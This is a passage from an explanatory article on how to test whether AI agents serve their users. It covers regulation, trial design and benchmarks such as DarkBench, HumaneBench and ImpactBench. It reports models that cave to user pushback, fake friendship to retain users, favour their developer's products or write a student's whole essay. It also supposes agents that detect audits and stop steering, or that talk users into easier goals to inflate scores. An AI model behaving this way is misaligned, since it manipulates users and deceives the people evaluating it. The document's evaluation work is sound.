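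Addictive design is a newer concern for European regulators. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users' well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, meant to cover addictive design in consumer products more widely. The EU's AI Act already bans manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover an assistant that keeps Lena talking for ten more minutes.

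American rules on chatbots that prolong use mostly protect children. A reminder every three hours also comes too late to counter the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues measured, which work in the minute or two after a user says goodbye. An early draft of California's law would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. Washington's law comes closest to addressing these tactics because it covers chatbots that feign distress when a user tries to leave, but that protection applies only to minors.

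European payment law offers a model for access. A 2015 directive requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees. The companies must identify themselves, and a bank may refuse them only for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. A similar rule for shops would require Lena's agent to identify itself to Amazon, and Amazon to show evidence before turning it away. Licensing is expensive, though, and a shop has less reason than a bank to accept it. Legislators would also have to decide whether the duty to admit every agent applies to small booksellers or only to companies of Amazon's size.

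## Testing whether an agent serves its user

A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce unless somebody can tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one. Suppose Lena submits her flood paper in June, co-written with a statistician her agent found, and rates the agent five out of five. Neither the submission nor the rating shows that the agent helped, because she might have met the same statistician at her conference in May and submitted in June anyway. To show that an agent advances its users' goals, a developer needs evidence that more users reach their goals with the agent than without it, or that they reach them sooner or with less money or effort.

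The measures that developers collect most easily don't show whether an agent serves its user. Satisfaction reflects only what the user saw, so Lena can be pleased with tool Y without ever hearing of tool X. Use can rise because the agent is slow or hard to leave. Public rankings in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers have further problems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) objects that the voters are anonymous volunteers who often judge after very little interaction, and that a single vote doesn't distinguish between many different qualities.

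Stated intentions are closer to the goal, but an agent can raise them without changing what users do. For example, if 60% of users say they will write to a statistician tomorrow and 20% do, a pep talk from the agent could raise the first figure to 80% without changing the second.

Even an agent that finishes the task may not serve its user. If Lena's goal were to learn the statistics of rare floods, an agent that did the analysis for her could leave her with what Denton and colleagues call a false sense of competence.

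### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what the user would have achieved without the agent, or with a plain alternative. The agent's effect is the difference:

effect = P(user reaches the goal with the agent) − P(user reaches the goal without it)

Nobody can observe Lena both with and without her agent in the same spring. But if researchers assign people at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the agent, and each group shows what would have happened to the other. Here are some invented results:

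| Group | Reached their goal |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 15% |
| Plain assistant that answers questions but doesn't track goals | 20% |
| Goal-serving agent | 25% |

A quarter of the agent's users reached their goals, ten percentage points more than with no assistant and five more than with an ordinary chatbot. The developer could truthfully advertise the one-quarter figure, but it includes users who would have reached their goals without the agent. The five-point difference is usually the fairest measure, because people without the agent would probably use an ordinary chatbot.

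Comparing users with people who never signed up is a poor substitute for random assignment, because people who install an agent to help them finish a paper are probably more determined to finish than the average researcher.

### A trial over three months

A trial that compares a goal-serving agent with an engagement-tuned one could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who want to do something achievable in three months, such as submitting a paper or finding a flat. Each person writes down the goal and what would count as reaching it. Independent raters score its difficulty.
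2. A computer assigns each person to one of the two agents at random, balancing the groups by type of goal and difficulty. The agents share the same underlying model, tools and appearance. The developer has tuned one for progress and delayed endorsement, and the other for long conversations and return visits.
3. Participants know that the trial compares two versions, but not which one they have. They can leave at any time, and an independent monitor can stop the trial if either version harms people.
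4. After three months, staff who don't know who had which agent check for evidence of completion, such as a journal's confirmation email. Participants say whether the agent's help was worth having and whether they still want the goal. The researchers also record time spent with the agent and ask about time spent on the goal elsewhere.
5. The researchers compare everyone as originally assigned, including people who stopped using the agent in the first week.

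The researchers should name completion as the main outcome in advance. If they tested three unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and reported whichever looked best, they would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists.

The other two outcomes help interpret the first. If completion rises but endorsement falls, the agent may have nagged people into finishing things they no longer wanted. If completion falls but endorsement rises, it may have helped people drop goals that had stopped making sense, as Lena's might if she got a permanent post. Spending less time with the agent is a good sign only if completion doesn't fall as well.

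This trial can show which agent is better, but not whether either is better than a plain assistant. Testing that would require a third group, given the plain assistant, and another thousand or so participants.

#### How many people it takes

Suppose 20% of people complete their goals with the engagement-tuned agent, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

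n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The value z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Therefore:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

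The trial needs about 2,180 people in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Rise in completion | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |

If 30% of participants don't answer after three months, the researchers need to recruit about 1,560 per group. But recruiting more people can't fix the bias that missing answers may cause. If only 5% of each group didn't answer, and those people had mostly failed with one agent and succeeded with the other, their absence could account for a five-point difference. Evidence that doesn't depend on a reply, such as a journal's records checked with permission, is therefore worth considerable effort to collect.

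When agents recommend people, the goal-serving agents may reach the best statisticians first. Users of the other agent then lose them, and the measured benefit wrongly includes this transfer. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving everyone in the same academic field the same agent. But people in one field tend to have similar results, so each extra person adds less information. With 50 participants per field and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, researchers need 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as many participants, or about 2,160 per group.

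### Why teams choose the faster measure

An engagement test is much quicker. Suppose users send an average of 10 messages a week, with a standard deviation of 15. Detecting a 25% rise, the same proportional change as from 20% to 25%, requires about 560 people per group for one week. A large product with 88,000 people per group can detect a 2% rise in the same amount of time.

A team could run 13 such tests in sequence while it waits for a single goal trial to finish. If it builds each version on the winner of the previous test, the agent in the trial will be out of use by the time the results arrive. A manager who has to decide before the trial ends will prefer the measure that is already available, even if everyone on the team cares more about users' goals.

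Platforms keep some users on an old version to check longer-term goals, and these groups would partly solve this problem. Comparing their completion rates with other users' after three months would test the combined effect of all the launches, including those the team chose by engagement. If the launches lowered completion rates overall, the comparison could show that, but not which launch was responsible.

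As an earlier sign of progress, the team could also check after two weeks how many users had taken a first concrete step, such as sending a message to a possible co-author. It would have to confirm over several full trials that changes that lead more users to take a first step also raise completion, because an agent that pushed Lena to write to anyone at all would do very well on first steps.

### Tests of behaviour

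Researchers have also built tests that need no human participants. These tests check what a model says in fixed scenarios, so a developer can run them before launch.

GoalPref-Bench, which Kelley and Riedl built for their study of personalisation, tests whether a model serves a user's long-term goal when it conflicts with an immediate preference. GPT-4o wrote 250 scenarios on subjects such as health and finance. In one, the user needs to keep to a budget but wants reasons to buy something now. The tested model receives the goal, the preference and facts the user is missing, such as costs and timelines. A simulated user then pushes back for ten rounds, asking for shortcuts and playing down the difficulties. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the advice still serves the goal.

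The advice drifted towards the preference, and the odds of the model giving way rose by about 40% per round. At that rate, a model with a 10% chance of giving way in the first round would have a 72% chance by the tenth. As in Kelley and Riedl's debates, personal objections made the model give way more often, but a short description of the user made no significant difference.

These results matter for any agent Lena can argue with every evening, but they come from one model, Qwen3 235B, which played both the agent and the user. The agent's instructions explained why an agreeable answer was tempting, which may have encouraged it to give one. The scoring counts every retreat from the goal as a failure, but a real person who objects ten times may have changed her mind.

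Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for manipulation that could serve the developer. They gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and had three language models assess the answers. Two of the categories are especially relevant to an agent's loyalty:

| Behaviour | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User retention: tries to create a sense of friendship, often by misrepresenting what it is | 77% | 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
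| Brand bias: favours its developer's own products | 29% | 1% (Mistral 7B) | 64% (GPT-4) |

Despite its name, the first category measures false friendliness in single replies, not whether anyone stays longer. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Kran and colleagues also claim that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but a model's answers can't show what its developer intended. Using three judges was sensible, because Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two did.

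HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests whether an instruction can make a model disregard its user's interests. It tested 15 models under three conditions in 800 situations, including teenagers' worries about their bodies, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. The models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% behaved harmfully after a simple prompt to ignore human interests, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. This is a warning for anyone whose agent runs on another company's model, because the agent's builder writes its instructions.

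The makers' event page, *Can AI Be Humane?*, also reports that nearly every model did poorly at respecting users' attention, and suggests this is because developers train models to maximise engagement. Training on users' approval could produce the same behaviour, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

#### Results for current models

In the most recent study, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 yes-or-no measures. They tested ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in simulated conversations of up to six exchanges. The table shows how often the models passed.

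| Source of the measures | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 benchmarks | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| HumaneBench | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| Emotional dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| Cognitive offloading (doing the user's thinking) | 51.9% | 22.9% |

In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in." This would probably have counted as a success in a satisfaction survey.

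The models invited the user to continue or come back in all but one of 60 conversations (1.7%). Each measure is based on the same small number of conversations, covering three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. Some of the invitations may also have been ordinary offers of help.

The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so these rates are probably much worse than in everyday use. They also can't show whether models have improved since the original HumaneBench, because the scenarios and scoring are different. The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten tested models, and Luna and its sibling Terra scored highest. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases that several experts reviewed, but the experts often disagreed with each other. On the four measures where the team could compare them, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73%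 of the time.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that passing a measure of support for users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. A developer could use these tests to reject a bad version overnight, but would still need the three-month trial to show that a version which passes helps users.

### Auditing for hidden steering

DarkBench looks for bias towards the developer's own products. To detect steering towards companies that pay, an auditor can change only the sponsor and see whether the ranking changes. For Lena's software, the agent would receive the same request, user profile, product facts and prices every time. In some runs tool X would be the sponsor, in others tool Y, and in the rest nobody. Answers vary from run to run, so the auditor needs many runs of each kind, preferably with many different requests. The results might look like this:

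| Sponsor | Agent ranks Y first |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| X | 29% |
| Y | 42% |

Y ranks first 13 percentage points more often when it pays than when its rival pays. About 210 runs per sponsor would be enough to detect a gap of that size. Detecting a smaller gap, such as a rise from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,370 runs per sponsor, which software can complete in hours.

The audit can miss a bias that the agent learned in training. Suppose the developer trained its agent on sales income in a year when Y's maker paid the most. The agent may favour Y whoever the sponsor is, so changing the sponsor would not reveal the bias. To catch this, the auditor would also have to compare the rankings with those of independent experts, or with those of a version trained without income data. The products should also include a free one, which no seller pays to promote.

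Several parties could run the audit, with different kinds of access:

| Auditor | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A copy of the live system in which it can change the sponsor | It can keep a bad result to itself |
| A regulator or hired auditor | The same copy, and records showing that it matches the live product | It depends on a law or contract to get in |
| A consumer group | Ordinary user accounts and an advertising account | It can't control what else changes |

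A consumer group that can't alter the developer's records could still test the agent by becoming a sponsor. It could advertise a product in randomly chosen weeks and ask the agent the same questions every week from new accounts. If the product ranked higher in the agent's supposedly independent answers only during the weeks it was advertised, that would be strong evidence that the agent steers users toward sponsors. However, a small campaign might not reveal favours the developer reserves for its biggest advertisers.

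### How each measure could be gamed

Once a team decides what to launch by how many users complete their goals, the easiest way to raise the completion rate is to encourage easy goals. Suppose 20% of users would finish a paper in three months, while 80% would finish an outline. An agent that persuades half of its users to settle for an outline raises its completion rate from 20% to 50%, but the share who finish a paper falls from 20% to 10%.

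The trial guards against this by judging each user's results against the goal they wrote down before using the agent. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their goals, so the researchers should report changed goals separately, ask users why they changed them, and compare how often goals change with each agent. If far more users of one agent lower their goals, the agent is probably the reason.

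The other measures have their own weak points:

| Measure | How to improve the score without helping | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of a learning goal | The agent does the work | Test what the user can do without the agent |
| Delayed endorsement | The agent flatters the user just before the survey | An outside body surveys a random sample at unannounced times |
| Time spent | The agent ends conversations early and leaves the user to struggle alone | Count all the time spent on the goal, in and out of the product |
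| Behaviour tests | The developer trains on the published scenarios | Use new scenarios that the developer hasn't seen |
| Sponsor audit | The agent detects the audit and stops steering | Use ordinary accounts and realistic requests |

Developers may train a model on a test with good intentions. Kran and colleagues, who created DarkBench, suggest using it to train manipulative behaviour out of models. This may well improve the models, but the DarkBench score of a model trained this way is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

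A developer can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* cites research showing that undisclosed private testing can distort public rankings. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Trial organisers can prevent this by making the developer register one version before the test and by publishing the result whatever it is.
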